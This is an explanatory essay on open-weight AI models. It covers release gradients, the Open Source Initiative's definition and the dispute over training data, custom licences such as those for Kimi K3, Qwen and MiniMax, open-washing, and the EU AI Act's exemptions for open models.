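# Open-Weight AI Models and Who Decides to Release Them

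## What is an open-weight model, and what does its developer decide at release?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone can download. Weights are the numbers a model acquires in training, which together determine how it behaves. The developer, the organisation that trains the model, usually keeps the training data and much of the training code private. Llama from the American company Meta and Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI are open-weight models. The models behind Claude, from the American company Anthropic, are closed, so outsiders can use them only through a service and cannot download the weights.

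Most of the models in dispute are foundation models. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021) introduced the term for any model trained on broad data that people can adapt to a wide range of tasks. A translation company and a hospital sorting radiology reports once needed separate models, but now both can adapt the same large one. Bommasani and colleagues chose the word "foundation" to convey that such a model is unfinished and that other things are built on it, including other people's products, which inherit its defects.

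### How training produces weights

A foundation model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple calculating units with connections between them. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit's output counts in the next unit's sum. A typical language model takes in text as numbers, passes them through the layers, and produces a probability for each word that might follow. The weights start out random, so the first predictions are useless. To train the model, the developer's software hides a word in a real text, as in "I like ___ sprouts", an example from Bommasani and colleagues. It has the network predict the word, measures the error, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. The hidden word is the correct answer, so nobody has to label the text by hand, and the developer can repeat the process over billions or trillions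 of examples.

This stage is called pre-training. It takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 independent experts published in February 2026. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The result is a file of numbers, the weights. The model's knowledge of French or chemistry is spread across them in a form that researchers can only partly decipher; programmers don't write it in as rules. GPT-2, which the American company OpenAI built in 2019, had 1.5 billion weights, while Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion.

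A freshly pre-trained model continues text but makes a poor assistant. The developer therefore fine-tunes it, training it further on chosen examples or on human ratings of its answers, so that it follows instructions and refuses certain requests. Fine-tuning changes the same weights as pre-training, by much the same method, but needs far less computing power. The model's refusals are therefore only a pattern in the weights, and someone who has the weights can train the model to stop refusing.

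Besides its weights, a model has an architecture, training data, training code, and documentation such as test results. The architecture is the plan of the layers and connections. Without it, the file of weights would be a meaningless list, so a developer that publishes weights normally also publishes the architecture and a short program for running the model. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, sorts these components by what outsiders can do with them. Some give access to the model itself, some help people judge its risks (the training data, the evaluations), and some help them rebuild it (the training code, the technical paper). A person with only the weights can run and alter a model but cannot retrace how it was made, which is one reason open-source definitions require more.

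### Using a service and holding a copy

A closed model runs on computers that the developer or its partner controls. The developer can log or filter a user's requests, or replace the model overnight. According to Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, the developer can also update safety filters, revoke a customer's access, monitor patterns of use, and shut down the service. A government can force a shutdown too. The US government abruptly withdrew Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models about a month before Kimi K3 appeared, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese start-up Moonshot unveils ‘world’s largest’ open AI model Kimi K3* (2026).

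Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own or rented computers without the developer seeing how they use it. A hospital can use the model without patient records leaving the building. A laboratory can examine the model's inner workings, fine-tune it into a derivative model, and share the result. The downloaded version stays the same for as long as they keep it. A fraudster can also run the model unseen, modify it, share it, and keep using the same version.

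In practice, few people run a large model themselves. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Release*, distinguish release, which makes a component available, from access, which is whether anyone can use it. They calculated that running Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, even in a compressed form, took at least eight Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $200,000 in early 2025, not counting servers and electricity. The largest DeepSeek model of the time needed about $256,000 worth of chips, though a small model distilled from it (trained on its outputs) would run on a personal computer. Kimi K3's weights take up 1.56 terabytes, so just holding them would take twelve Nvidia H200 chips, which have 141 gigabytes of memory each.

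Most users of a big open-weight model therefore go through a host, a company that runs the model on its own computers and sells access. Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after it launched K3 as a service, because demand had overwhelmed its computing capacity, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. It released the weights a week later. That day, seven providers were already offering the model through the marketplace OpenRouter, most at Moonshot's own price, the software developer Willison (2026) noted in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*. The power to log and filter those providers' traffic and cut off their customers had moved from the developer to the host, and a customer who disliked one host could try another.

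*Beyond Open vs. Closed* (Bateman, Baer and colleagues, 2024), a statement by eighteen experts from AI companies, universities and civil society, points out that keeping control of a model does not deliver the safety that closure makes possible if the developer barely monitors the model's use.

### The range of release options

In a 2023 paper, Solaiman arranged the options for releasing a model along a gradient of six levels, which is now a common way to describe them. Most of the examples below are Solaiman's.

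| Level | What outsiders get | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fully closed | Nothing, or an announcement | Gopher (DeepMind) |
| Staged | More of the system at each step | GPT-2 (OpenAI) |
| Hosted | An app or chat window | Midjourney |
| API | A connection through which other software can send requests, and sometimes fine-tune | GPT-3 (OpenAI) |
| Downloadable | The weights, but not every component | Llama 4 (Meta) |
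| Fully open | Weights, data, code and documentation | GPT-J (EleutherAI) |

An open-weight model is any model in the last two rows of the table. Outside research gets easier and misuse gets harder to control towards the bottom of the table.

The gradient is useful, but it puts different kinds of choices on one scale. Staging concerns timing, and a staged release can end at any of the other levels. Gating, which means admitting only approved people, concerns who gets access, so Solaiman treats it as something a developer can add to hosted, API or downloadable access. The gradient also takes little account of licences. Solaiman classes BLOOM, a language model that more than a thousand researchers built together, as fully open, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* places it one level lower because its licence restricts what people may do with it. Bateman and colleagues instead describe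 a range of options for each component over who receives what, when and how, which seems a better description of what a developer has to decide.

### The parts of a release decision

A decision about whether to release a model can become a decision about when, as it did with GPT-2. OpenAI announced the model in February 2019 but published only the smallest of its four versions, with 124 million weights. It held back the rest for fear that people would use them to write fake news, impersonate others in email or automate abuse. It then released the other three in May, August and November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) explains that the nine months gave OpenAI time to study each size before publishing the next, and gave everyone else time to get used to machine-written text. During that period, OpenAI found people discussing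 misuse but little sign of anyone carrying it out.

While OpenAI was withholding the full GPT-2 model, students at two universities separately reproduced it. One decided against publishing, while the other group released a similar model, partly to prove that it could be done. OpenAI conceded that secrecy was no longer workable once it had described the model and released the smaller versions, since a motivated group could replicate the rest. Delaying a release therefore gives a developer time, but how much depends on how soon someone else can build an equivalent model.

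The developer also decides who gets the model. While the public had only the small versions of GPT-2, four universities and institutes got research access to the larger ones, under a legal agreement or through a secure interface. Restricting access works tolerably well when the model stays on the developer's computers, but badly when the developer shares the files. The British company Stability AI planned to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted model first and publish the weights later, but the weights leaked twelve days into the hosted release.

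The developer also decides which components to publish. With K3, Moonshot released the weights, a technical report on its training methods, and three of the software tools it had used in training, according to its notice *Kimi K3开放日* ("Kimi K3 Open Day"), carried by the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. The list did not include the training data, so the release did not show which books or websites had gone into K3.

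Finally, the developer chooses a licence, which sets the legal terms for using the downloaded files. K3's licence allows most uses for free. But Willison reports that a company that sells access to models must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially if the company and its affiliates have combined revenue above $20 million over twelve months. This condition applies to the companies that could take Moonshot's customers. A licence can restrain a large host with a legal department, but it has no technical effect on the files, so people can run the model without ever reading the terms.

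### Why a developer cannot take weights back

Once people have downloaded a model file, its publisher cannot delete their copies. Platforms such as Hugging Face and GitHub can remove a model from their sites, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats this as a significant barrier to casual wrongdoers. A determined person can still get the file from somebody who kept it or posted it elsewhere. For this reason, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written jointly by the Chinese developer Z.AI and the safety organisation Concordia AI, calls release "one-directional". A developer can release a closed model later, but it cannot undo the release.

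Publishing the weights also makes a model harder to repair. If a developer finds a flaw in a model it hosts, it can correct the flaw for every customer at once. If the weights are public, it can post a corrected version, but the old copies keep working, and so do the derivative models that other people have made from them. The developer can still ask a platform to take the model down, sue over the licence, or keep its next model closed, though none of these steps undoes the release. Zhang's conclusion that none of the developer's former controls exists after publication is therefore a little too strong.

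A developer in doubt thus has a reason to wait, because it can still choose later whether to release the model. I don't think this reason is decisive, and neither do most of the people who stress it. Delay hurts researchers and small companies that have no other way of getting a strong model. Users also want permanence. A business that has built its product on a downloaded model knows that nobody can withdraw it, an assurance that customers of Fable and Mythos did not have.

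### From GPT-2 to Kimi K3

After November 2019, OpenAI published no open-weight language models for almost six years. Solaiman's survey of the period up to 2022 shows that large companies mostly closed their strongest systems, while groups founded on a principle of openness, such as EleutherAI, published theirs. Meta, by contrast with other large companies, began its open-weight Llama series in 2023. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which performed about as well as OpenAI's closed o1 on several standard tests. OpenAI returned to open weights in August 2025 with two models named gpt-oss. More than half of the foundation models on the market that year were open-weight, according to *AI openness*, an article from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, first as a service in the middle of the month and then as a download on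 the 27th. In the launch post on its Kimi website, Moonshot conceded that K3 still trailed two closed models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT 5.6 Sol, but put it ahead of the others it had tested.

### Public-interest AI and the question of who decides

Public-interest AI is AI that people build or govern to serve the public, and they are accountable to the public for it. The project publicinterest.ai has a more exact working definition with six conditions, which the German science news service idw lists: justification, equity, participatory design or deliberation, technical standards and safeguards, openness to validation, and sustainability. Several of these concern how people develop a system rather than what it does. Someone has to give reasons for it, the people it affects should help shape it, and outsiders must be able to check it.

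By that list, publishing weights is neither sufficient nor strictly necessary for openness. It helps outsiders check a model, but it doesn't ensure that anyone outside the company took part in the decision or heard the reasons for it. Bateman and colleagues imagine a closed model from a charity that governs itself transparently and gives free support to users in poor countries, and they count it as open in some of the senses that matter.

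People who hold this view have a further reason to ask who decides. Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, observe that nearly everyone endorses the public interest but there is no agreement on what it requires. Two people can sincerely invoke it to argue for and against the same release. Someone therefore has to judge what it requires, and it matters who that is and how others can dispute the judgement. For release decisions, it has mostly been a small number of for-profit companies, which according to Bateman and colleagues weighed the considerations largely in private. The AI Action Summit in Paris made public-interest AI one of its five themes in February 2025, but the researcher Birhane, in *Bending the arc of AI towards the public interest*, complained that the summit had overlooked the consolidation of corporate power.

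The weights of K3 are surely worth the same to a laboratory in Nairobi whether a board, a parliament or a single founder approved their release. Who decides still matters, because developers are not obviously well placed to know whether a release is a good one. Solaiman grants that they understand their own systems best, but adds that judging the wider effects takes kinds of expertise that one organisation rarely has. Outsiders can press a company to reverse most of its decisions, but published weights can't be recalled, so objections would have to be heard before release.

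## How does an open-weight release differ from open-source AI?

An open-weight release lets people run and alter a trained model. Open-source AI, as the American non-profit Open Source Initiative defines it, must also come with the code and information a skilled person would need to build a similar model, and anyone must be free to use it for any purpose. People often use the two terms interchangeably, according to the Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026). Kimi K3 and Meta's Llama 2 are open-weight but not open source by the Initiative's definition.

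### What open source means in software

Programmers write source code, which other programmers can read. In a language such as C, a compiler translates source code into binary code, the instructions a computer runs. If a company sells only the binary code, its customers can run the program, but they can't easily see how it works, and changing it is slow and unreliable.

An open-source licence gives everyone the freedom to use a program for any purpose, study it, modify it, and share it, changed or unchanged. Binary code alone is hard to study or modify, so the Initiative's Open Source Definition, its standard for software, requires the publisher to include the source code in the form a programmer would prefer to modify. It also forbids the publisher from deliberately scrambling that code.

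Licences differ within these rules. The MIT and Apache 2.0 licences let people do almost anything with the code as long as they keep the copyright notice. The GNU General Public License also requires anyone who distributes a modified version to put it under the same licence. The Initiative accepts all of these. It does not accept a licence that bans military use or requires large companies to ask permission, because open-source software must be free to use for any purpose. *The G7 on Open Source vs Open Weights*, a tecosystems post from the analyst firm RedMonk, describes the result as binary, with code either open source or not.

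AI models fit these rules badly, because nobody writes the weights. Weights resemble binary code in that people can't read them and a computer produced them from the training data and training code. But they also resemble source code, since people who want to change a model normally fine-tune its weights. Much of the argument about open-source AI is over which comparison is better.

### What the Open Source AI Definition requires

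The Open Source Initiative released version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition in October 2024, after working on it with volunteers from across the field. The definition keeps the four freedoms and lists what people must receive to exercise them.

The developer must make the weights available under terms that the Initiative approves. It must publish the complete code for training and running the model, including the training settings and the code that filtered the data. It must also publish what the definition calls "data information", a description of the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build a "substantially equivalent" system. The description has to cover where all the data came from and how the developer selected, labelled and filtered it. The developer must also list the publicly available data and the data that others can get from third parties, even for a fee,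 and state where to find it.

These requirements apply whatever the developer calls its release, so describing it as "open source weights" rather than an open-source system doesn't avoid them. By this definition, a file of weights released alone isn't open source, even under the most permissive licence.

The definition of open-source AI does not cover safety. The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* treats responsible development and government regulation as a separate topic, and notes that nothing in the definition prevents a developer from behaving responsibly.

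The same document sorts training data into four classes, according to what the law allows:

- Open data is data that anyone may copy and pass on. The developer must share it.
- Public data, such as web pages, is data that others can inspect for as long as it stays online. The developer must state where it is.
- Obtainable data is data that others can get for themselves, sometimes by paying. The developer must again state where.
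- Unshareable data, such as patient records, stays private. The developer must describe it so well that a hospital could assemble a dataset of the same structure from its own patients.

This explanation is stricter than the definition itself. It says a developer must provide all legally shareable data, while the definition requires only a description of the data and a list of sources. A company that owned a dataset and could lawfully publish it might therefore keep it private and still argue that it met the definition.

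### The dispute over training data

Critics object that a model without its data isn't open source. In the Open Source Alliance's *Open Weight Definition (OWD)*, Sam Johnston, who convenes a network of open-source communities, said, "For AI, the data is the source." Bruce Perens, who wrote the original Open Source Definition, has similarly suggested that both the software and the training data count as source code.

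The critics mainly worry that without the training data, people can't fully study a model or rebuild it. Suppose a researcher suspects that a model scored well on a medical exam because the questions were in its training data. To check, the researcher needs to search the text, and a general description of it isn't enough. Because people can't rebuild the model, they also can't independently confirm that the published method produces the published weights.

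The Initiative first answers that training data is not source code. Programmers write the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and anyone can reliably rebuild its binary from the source. Language models aren't written this way, and even their creators struggle to repeat a training run and get the same result. During the drafting, volunteer groups examined existing models and concluded that people who want to modify a model need the training and data-processing code more than the data.

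The Initiative's second answer is that many countries let developers train on material that copyright or privacy law stops them from passing on. Indigenous communities also protect much of their knowledge under their own rules, which don't fit with open sharing. Even public-domain works cause trouble, since a book may be out of copyright in one country and protected in another. If the definition required developers to share all the data, the Initiative argues, open-source AI would shrink to the few things people can train on fully open data, which would rule out open-source medical AI built on patient records.

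The first answer works well for modifying a model but poorly for studying it. A company that wants K3 to write in its house style can fine-tune the weights without the original data, but the researcher with the exam questions needs that data. The Initiative also holds that outsiders should be able to modify a system on equal terms with its developer, which is impossible when the data can't be shared. The developer can retrain on the patient records at any time. Another hospital can approximate them with its own records, but a university computer scientist has no patients to collect records from.

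The legal answer is stronger, but it justifies withholding only data that a developer can't share, while the definition also lets developers withhold data they could share. In May 2026 the digital ministers of the G7 (2026), a group of large advanced economies, adopted a non-binding set of labels that allow data to be missing only where sharing it is legally or technically impossible. The Open Source Initiative helped draft those labels and points out that they are stricter than its own definition on this point, so it can hardly consider the narrower exception unworkable.

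The prediction that a stricter rule would confine open-source AI to a niche is hard to assess, because open-source AI is already in a niche under the present rule. The looser requirement was supposed to let open-source developers train on the same kinds of data as everyone else. But leading commercial developers mostly don't publish a full description of their data either, and tecosystems calls adoption of the definition "minimal". RedMonk's post accepts one camp's point that nobody can replicate a model whose data is missing, and the other's that the licensing and size of these datasets make publishing them impractical. It concludes that no single definition can satisfy everyone.

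The definition has had defenders. Ayah Bdeir, who led AI strategy at the non-profit Mozilla, said in ADMIN Magazine's *Open Source AI Definition Now Available* (2024) that the definition required more information about data than many supposedly open-source models provided. That is true, and K3 is a good example. But in August 2026 Mozilla published its own framework in *A New Approach to Open Source AI* (2026), and the *AI Openness Report July 2026* (2026), from the British open-technology body OpenUK, says the definition "did not gain support". The Open Source Initiative now seems ready to reconsider the definition. Its *Open Source AI Fellowship Announced at UN Open Source Week* describes a two-year research programme that will explore possible revisions, and its *Open Source AI Salons* (2026) reports that the Initiative held the first of a series of meetings on the definition's future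 in November 2026.

### Names for the middle ground

Most downloadable models are neither closed nor open source. Two projects have tried to describe them properly, one by naming the category and the other by grading the models.

The Open Weight Definition comes from Johnston's Open Source Alliance, which presented it at the Paris AI Action Summit in February 2025. It adapts the Open Source Definition to weights with as few changes as possible. The draft text, OpenWeight's *Open Weight Definition (OWD)*, says developers should use the term "open weight" instead of "open source" when a model's training data is missing or doesn't have a suitable licence. It concedes that people may be limited in how far they can study and modify such a model. It also aims to relieve pressure on the term "open source" by giving developers that can't publish their data a respectable alternative.

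The draft never seems to have got much further, and the published text was still labelled "Draft v0.1" in March 2026. OpenUK reports that people have shifted from talking about open-source models to open-weight ones, but they rarely mean what Johnston meant. According to TechTarget's *A legal minefield*, many people use "open-weight" for any model they can download and run themselves, whatever its licence. Johnston's definition is modelled on the Open Source Definition, so it would presumably exclude a model such as K3, whose licence treats some companies differently from others.

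The Model Openness Framework comes from Generative AI Commons, a working group at the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source projects. The group introduced the final version in April 2024, six months before the Initiative finished its definition. It separates completeness, meaning which parts of a model the developer publishes, from openness, meaning the licences on those parts. It covers 17 components and has three classes, which Brockmeier (2026), in *MOT*, describes in an article for the Linux news site LWN:

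- A Class III "Open Model" is the lowest class. People can use the model freely, fine-tune it and build products on it.
- Class II adds the code for training, running and testing the model, so that people can understand how the developer trained it and check its test results.
- A Class I "Open Science Model" adds the training data, a research paper and the other parts that people need to make a similar model.

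The framework gives no class to a model whose licence is too restrictive, however much its developer has published. A company can release its data, its code and a long technical paper, and its model will still not qualify for the lowest class if one clause in the licence forbids commercial use.

People still use the framework through a website called the Model Openness Tool. But code, data and documents traditionally have different kinds of licence, and academic researchers found it hard to work out which licence to use for each part of their release, according to *For Approval*, a message on the Open Source Initiative's licence-review mailing list. The Linux Foundation responded with OpenMDW, a single permissive licence for a whole release. The Linux Foundation (2026) published version 1.1 in May 2026 and announced that the chip maker Nvidia would use it for future models in four of its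 families, including Nemotron. In August, the foundation submitted the licence to the Initiative for approval.

The OpenMDW license makes it simpler for developers to grant rights over whatever they publish, but it doesn't require them to publish more. A developer could release only a model's weights under OpenMDW, and that release would still fall far short of the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI.

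Some people would rather grade openness than define it. Amanda Brock, who runs OpenUK, told Bridgwater (2025) in *Open Weight Definition Adds Balance To Open Source AI Integrity* that setting levels of openness for each component was more practical than having "a small group" write a definition that wasn't fit for purpose. A grade gives more information, but a buyer or a court often needs a yes or no. A scale with three classes and 17 components can't provide that until somebody decides which class is good enough.

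### How licences narrow an open-weight release

Some open-weight models have ordinary open-source licences. The Chinese company Alibaba released Qwen3.8-27B, a model small enough to run on a good personal computer, under Apache 2.0 in August 2026. Anyone can sell access to it or build a rival product on it without telling Alibaba. Other developers write their own licences, which usually start with the permissive wording of the MIT licence and then restrict some of the rights it grants.

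Meta's Llama licence allows free commercial use for companies with fewer than 700 million monthly active users, and larger ones need a separate licence, according to Forkast's *Alibaba pioneers revenue share on open weight models*. Only a handful of technology giants are that big, but the restriction is enough to stop the licence from counting as open source.

The Chinese company MiniMax set much stricter terms for its model M2.7. The licence, reproduced in ScanCode LicenseDB's *MiniMax Non-Commercial License 2026* (2026), allows non-commercial use free of charge but requires MiniMax's prior written permission for any commercial use. This restriction also covers derivative models, including fine-tuned versions. An appendix bans some uses outright, including any military purpose and spreading false information with intent to harm.

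The licence doesn't make clear what counts as commercial. It expressly permits "personal use", including running the model on your own machine for coding and developing applications, but it defines commercial use as anything primarily intended for commercial advantage or payment. A freelance programmer who runs M2.7 at home to write code for a paying client seems to fall under both clauses. Richard Fontana, a lawyer at the software company Red Hat, told TechTarget that unfamiliar terms and unclear drafting of this sort create a legal risk that real open-source licences don't. Businesses have had decades to learn what the MIT licence allows, but they need a lawyer to review each new custom licence.

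Kimi K3's licence is aimed at hosts, which it defines as businesses that give others access to a language model and meaningful control over its inputs, settings or training data. Moonshot released its earlier K2 model in July 2025 under what it called a modified MIT licence, which added only a requirement that very large products display the model's name. K3 keeps that requirement for products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue, and adds the separate agreement for hosts that take in more than $20 million over twelve months.

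The details matter a good deal here:

- All revenue counts, including money that has nothing to do with K3. A cloud company with sales of $25 million would need an agreement even if K3 brought in only $1,000 of it.
- A host above the threshold needs the agreement for any commercial use of K3, so it couldn't build the model into a customer-service product without one either.
- A supermarket chain with sales of $10 billion needs no agreement to put K3 inside its shopping app, provided that it doesn't also run a hosting business.
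- A marketplace that only passes requests on to other companies' computers doesn't count as a host.
- Purely internal use is exempt, and so is use through Moonshot's own products or its certified partners.

Interconnected's *Kimi's tightrope* calls the threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models already exceeds it. Nearly every established host therefore has to negotiate with Moonshot.

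Alibaba's licence for its largest model, Qwen3.8-Max, similarly requires a separate agreement from hosts with revenue above $50 million a year, as Forkast's *Open Weights, Closed Revenue Ceiling* (2026) and *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* report. The same rule applies to makers of AI assistants for coding and office work. The licence for a smaller model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, requires a separate agreement from all such businesses, whatever their revenue. That licence, the Qwen Community License 1.0, defines an "AI Work Assistant" by reference to Alibaba's own products, Qoder and QwenWork. A two-person start-up with no income would therefore need Alibaba's permission to build a rival coding assistant on Flash-Next, but a retailer with a billion customers could use the model in a shopping assistant without permission, as long as it displayed the model's name.

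Forkast describes these terms as a revenue share, in which hosts pay the developer part of what they earn from the model. The companies may well agree to that, but neither the K3 licence nor the Qwen Community License mentions a revenue share. Each requires only that the host make a separate deal. A host therefore can't tell from the published terms what the model will cost, and Moonshot can charge different hosts different prices or turn one away.

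A developer can also leave features out of the weights it releases. On the download page for Qwen3.8-Max, Qwen says that the public weights handle only text, while the version on Alibaba's service also accepts images and has built-in tools. So people who compare Alibaba's service with a rival host may not be comparing the same product.

It is uncertain how far courts would enforce any of these licences. A software licence permits things that copyright would otherwise forbid, and courts haven't settled whether copyright protects weights. The Open Source Initiative takes no position on this, so its definition refers to "terms" for weights and "licences" for code. If copyright doesn't protect weights, a developer might have to rely on contract law, which is harder to use against someone who got the files from a third party and never agreed to any terms.

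### Three models tested against the definition

A model can fail to meet the definition because of what its developer withholds, its licence, or both. The table compares three models against each requirement. The American research institute Ai2 published the data and code for its language model OLMo along with the weights. Qwen3.8-27B has a permissive licence but little documentation. Kimi K3 has somewhat more documentation, but its licence is restrictive.

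| Requirement | OLMo | Qwen3.8-27B | Kimi K3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Use for any purpose without asking | Met | Met | Not met: large hosts need an agreement |
| Study the system and inspect its parts | Met | Partly met: weights and architecture | Partly met: also a technical report and three training tools |
| Modify for any purpose | Met | Partly met: legally free, but without the training code | Partly met: the same gap, and large hosts need an agreement for commercial use |
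| Share, changed or unchanged | Met | Met | Partly met: anyone may share it, but the conditions on hosts still apply |
| Data information | Met: the dataset is public | Not met | Not met |
| Complete training and running code | Met | Not met: no training code | Not met: only some of the training code |
| Weights under approved terms | Met | Met: Apache 2.0 | Not met: public weights, restrictive terms |

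OLMo's column is based on a test that volunteers ran while the Initiative was drafting the definition. The volunteers also passed Pythia, Amber, CrystalCoder and Google's T5, and failed Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral. The Initiative stresses that these results are not certifications. It reviews licences but won't review individual models, so no official body can confirm that a model is open source.

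The volunteers also found three models, BLOOM, StarCoder2 and Falcon, that would probably pass if their developers changed only the licence. That wouldn't be enough for Moonshot's K3. Moonshot could quickly delete the two clauses about large companies, but it would still have to document everything it trained K3 on, as Alibaba would for Qwen3.8-27B.

Qwen3.8-27B and K3 are each more open in a different way. A small cloud company would prefer the Qwen model because the licence lets it keep selling the model however large the company grows. A researcher who studies training methods would learn more from K3. The Model Openness Framework's distinction between completeness and openness is therefore more useful than a single scale, even if the classes built on it are clumsy.

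Qwen3.8-27B also shows why a model shouldn't be judged by its licence alone. Five of the ten most-used open models in a 2026 Mozilla report had a licence approved by the Open Source Initiative, but the Initiative points out that this doesn't mean that any of them meets its definition of open-source AI. Apache 2.0 grants rights over whatever the developer releases. For ordinary software, that includes the source code, so the licence is a good sign that the whole program is open. The developer of a model may have released only the weights.

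### Open-washing

Open-washing means presenting a model as more open than it is, usually by calling it open source. The term is based on "greenwashing", which means exaggerating how environmentally friendly a product is. The best-known accusations are against Meta, which promoted Llama 2 as open source. According to OpenUK, these accusations reached the mainstream press.

The charge that Llama 2 is not open source is hard to answer, because its limit on large companies would have disqualified an ordinary program long before anyone wrote a definition for AI. Alibaba faces a similar complaint. It calls Qwen the world's most-downloaded open-source model family, according to eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0 as Max Model Adds Licensing Limits*, but its flagship model has a custom licence and restrictions on competitors.

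People who re-upload models are also responsible. The slides for *MOT*, a talk by Le Hors (2026), an IBM engineer who works on the Model Openness Framework, list "illegally converted licenses" among the problems. This happens when someone downloads a model, fine-tunes it, and uploads the result under a more permissive licence than the original allows. A start-up could build a paid product on a version of M2.7 that a stranger had relabelled as MIT, and breach MiniMax's terms without ever seeing them. Le Hors said in the talk that Brockmeier reports that many people assume they can do whatever they like with anything on Hugging Face.

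In other cases the charge is less fair, because it assumes a standard that people don't share. The G7 ministers acknowledge that the meaning of open-source AI "remains contested". A developer that releases its weights under Apache 2.0 and calls them open source is using an open-source licence, and may honestly think that this is what the term means. Even a developer that fully meets the Initiative's definition, the best known, can face the charge, because Johnston's side would deny the label to any model whose data is missing.

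More simply, the G7 ministers recommend that anyone who calls a model open should state which parts are available and with what restrictions. They also reserve the label "Open Weights" for models with an open-source licence and use "Weights Available" for those with restrictions, such as K3 and M2.7. Moonshot has taken a small step of this kind by no longer describing its terms as a modified MIT licence. But developers have reasons to prefer the vaguer term "open source". It has a good reputation among programmers, and in the European Union it can also exempt developers from some legal duties.

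## How do laws and government policies define openness?

Lawmakers define openness to decide who has a legal duty, so the definition varies with the duty. The European Union's AI Act excuses the developers of some open models from paperwork, depending on whether the licence lets people use the model freely and whether anyone has to pay. American export rules govern what companies may send abroad, so it matters whether foreigners can already download the model. A model can meet one definition but not the other, and neither requires the full account of training data that the Open Source Initiative wants.

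### What the EU exempts

The AI Act's duties for "general-purpose AI models", roughly what researchers call foundation models, have applied since August 2025. They fall on the developer, wherever it is based, once the model is on the EU market. Uploading the weights to a public site where Europeans can download them counts as putting the model on that market.

Article 53(2) of the EU AI Act exempts developers of some open models from some of the Act's requirements. To qualify, according to the European Commission's *Article 53*, a developer must release the model under a "free and open-source licence" that allows "access, usage, modification, and distribution". The developer must also publish the weights, along with information on the model's architecture and how to use it, but can keep the training data and training code private.

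A model that qualifies is exempt from three duties unless it poses what the Act calls systemic risk, meaning it is capable enough to cause large-scale harm.

| Duty | Qualifying open model | Open model with systemic risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Keep technical documentation for the authorities | Exempt | Applies |
| Give documentation to companies that build on the model | Exempt | Applies |
| Appoint a representative in the EU, if the developer is outside it | Exempt | Applies |
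| Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law | Applies | Applies |
| Publish a summary of the training content | Applies | Applies |
| Assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents | Does not arise | Applies |

The Commission, the EU's executive, justifies the exemption on the grounds that open models help research and the European economy, and that a developer that has published its weights, architecture and instructions has already been fairly transparent. That transparency doesn't extend to copyright, because the weights don't show whether the developer left out works whose authors had opted out, as EU law allows them to do. The developer must therefore still provide the copyright policy and the summary.

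*Recital 104* of the EU AI Act, as reproduced by the European Commission, states that transparency and an open-source licence are not sufficient reason to exempt a model with systemic risk from the Act's obligations. The Act presumes that risk in any model whose training took more than 10^25 calculations. Training takes roughly six calculations per weight for every token, which is a word or piece of a word. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Its training therefore took about 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or 3.8 × 10^25, calculations, nearly four times the threshold. The exemption for open-source models is therefore most useful to developers of small and medium-sized models.

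The EU amended the AI Act in 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI, but the consolidated text of 27 July shows no change to Article 53. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Kimi K3 came out in July 2026, so this grace period does not apply to it.

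### Which licences qualify in the EU

The phrase "free and open-source licence" was open to interpretation. *Open Source and AI*, by the French consultancy inno3, warned that the phrase would encourage open-washing because developers could publish supposedly open models under restrictive terms. The paper also objected that the Act guarantees neither access to the training data nor a practical way to rebuild the model.

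In July 2025 the Commission published guidelines that largely answer the complaint about licences. Under them, a model doesn't qualify if its licence withholds any of the four rights. The law firm Slaughter and May's *What do the open source exemptions for GPAI models mean for you* gives two examples of disqualifying terms: a limit to non-commercial or research use, and a requirement for an extra licence above a certain number of users. The first rules out MiniMax's M2.7, and the second rules out Meta's Llama models. The guidelines also exclude licences that forbid redistribution or require a separate commercial licence for particular uses.

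A developer can still require credit and require people to share modified versions on the same terms. It can also ban some uses on safety grounds, if the ban is proportionate to a significant risk and doesn't unfairly single out particular groups. The Commission is more lenient here than the Open Source Initiative. A developer that forbids people to use its model to design nerve agents could keep the EU exemption, but its licence would not meet the Initiative's standard.

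On money, the Commission is stricter. A model loses the exemption if the developer charges for access, and also in several less obvious cases:

- The model is free for academic use, but commercial or large-scale users must pay.
- Users have to buy support or maintenance to get the model.
- The model is available only on the developer's own site, which charges for access or carries advertising.
- Users must hand over personal data for any purpose other than keeping the model secure.

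A developer may sell optional extras, such as consulting or a premium version with more features, and keep the exemption as long as the basic model stays free to use. Qwen3.8-Max loses the exemption because its licence requires large hosts to make a separate agreement, not because Alibaba's public weights lack the image input available in the paid version.

Under the guidelines, someone who modifies a model takes on a developer's duties only if the change is significant. The Commission's rough test is whether the modification took more than a third as much computing as training the original. Ordinary fine-tuning takes far less. A company that exceeds that threshold has to document only its own modification, unless the original model posed systemic risk.

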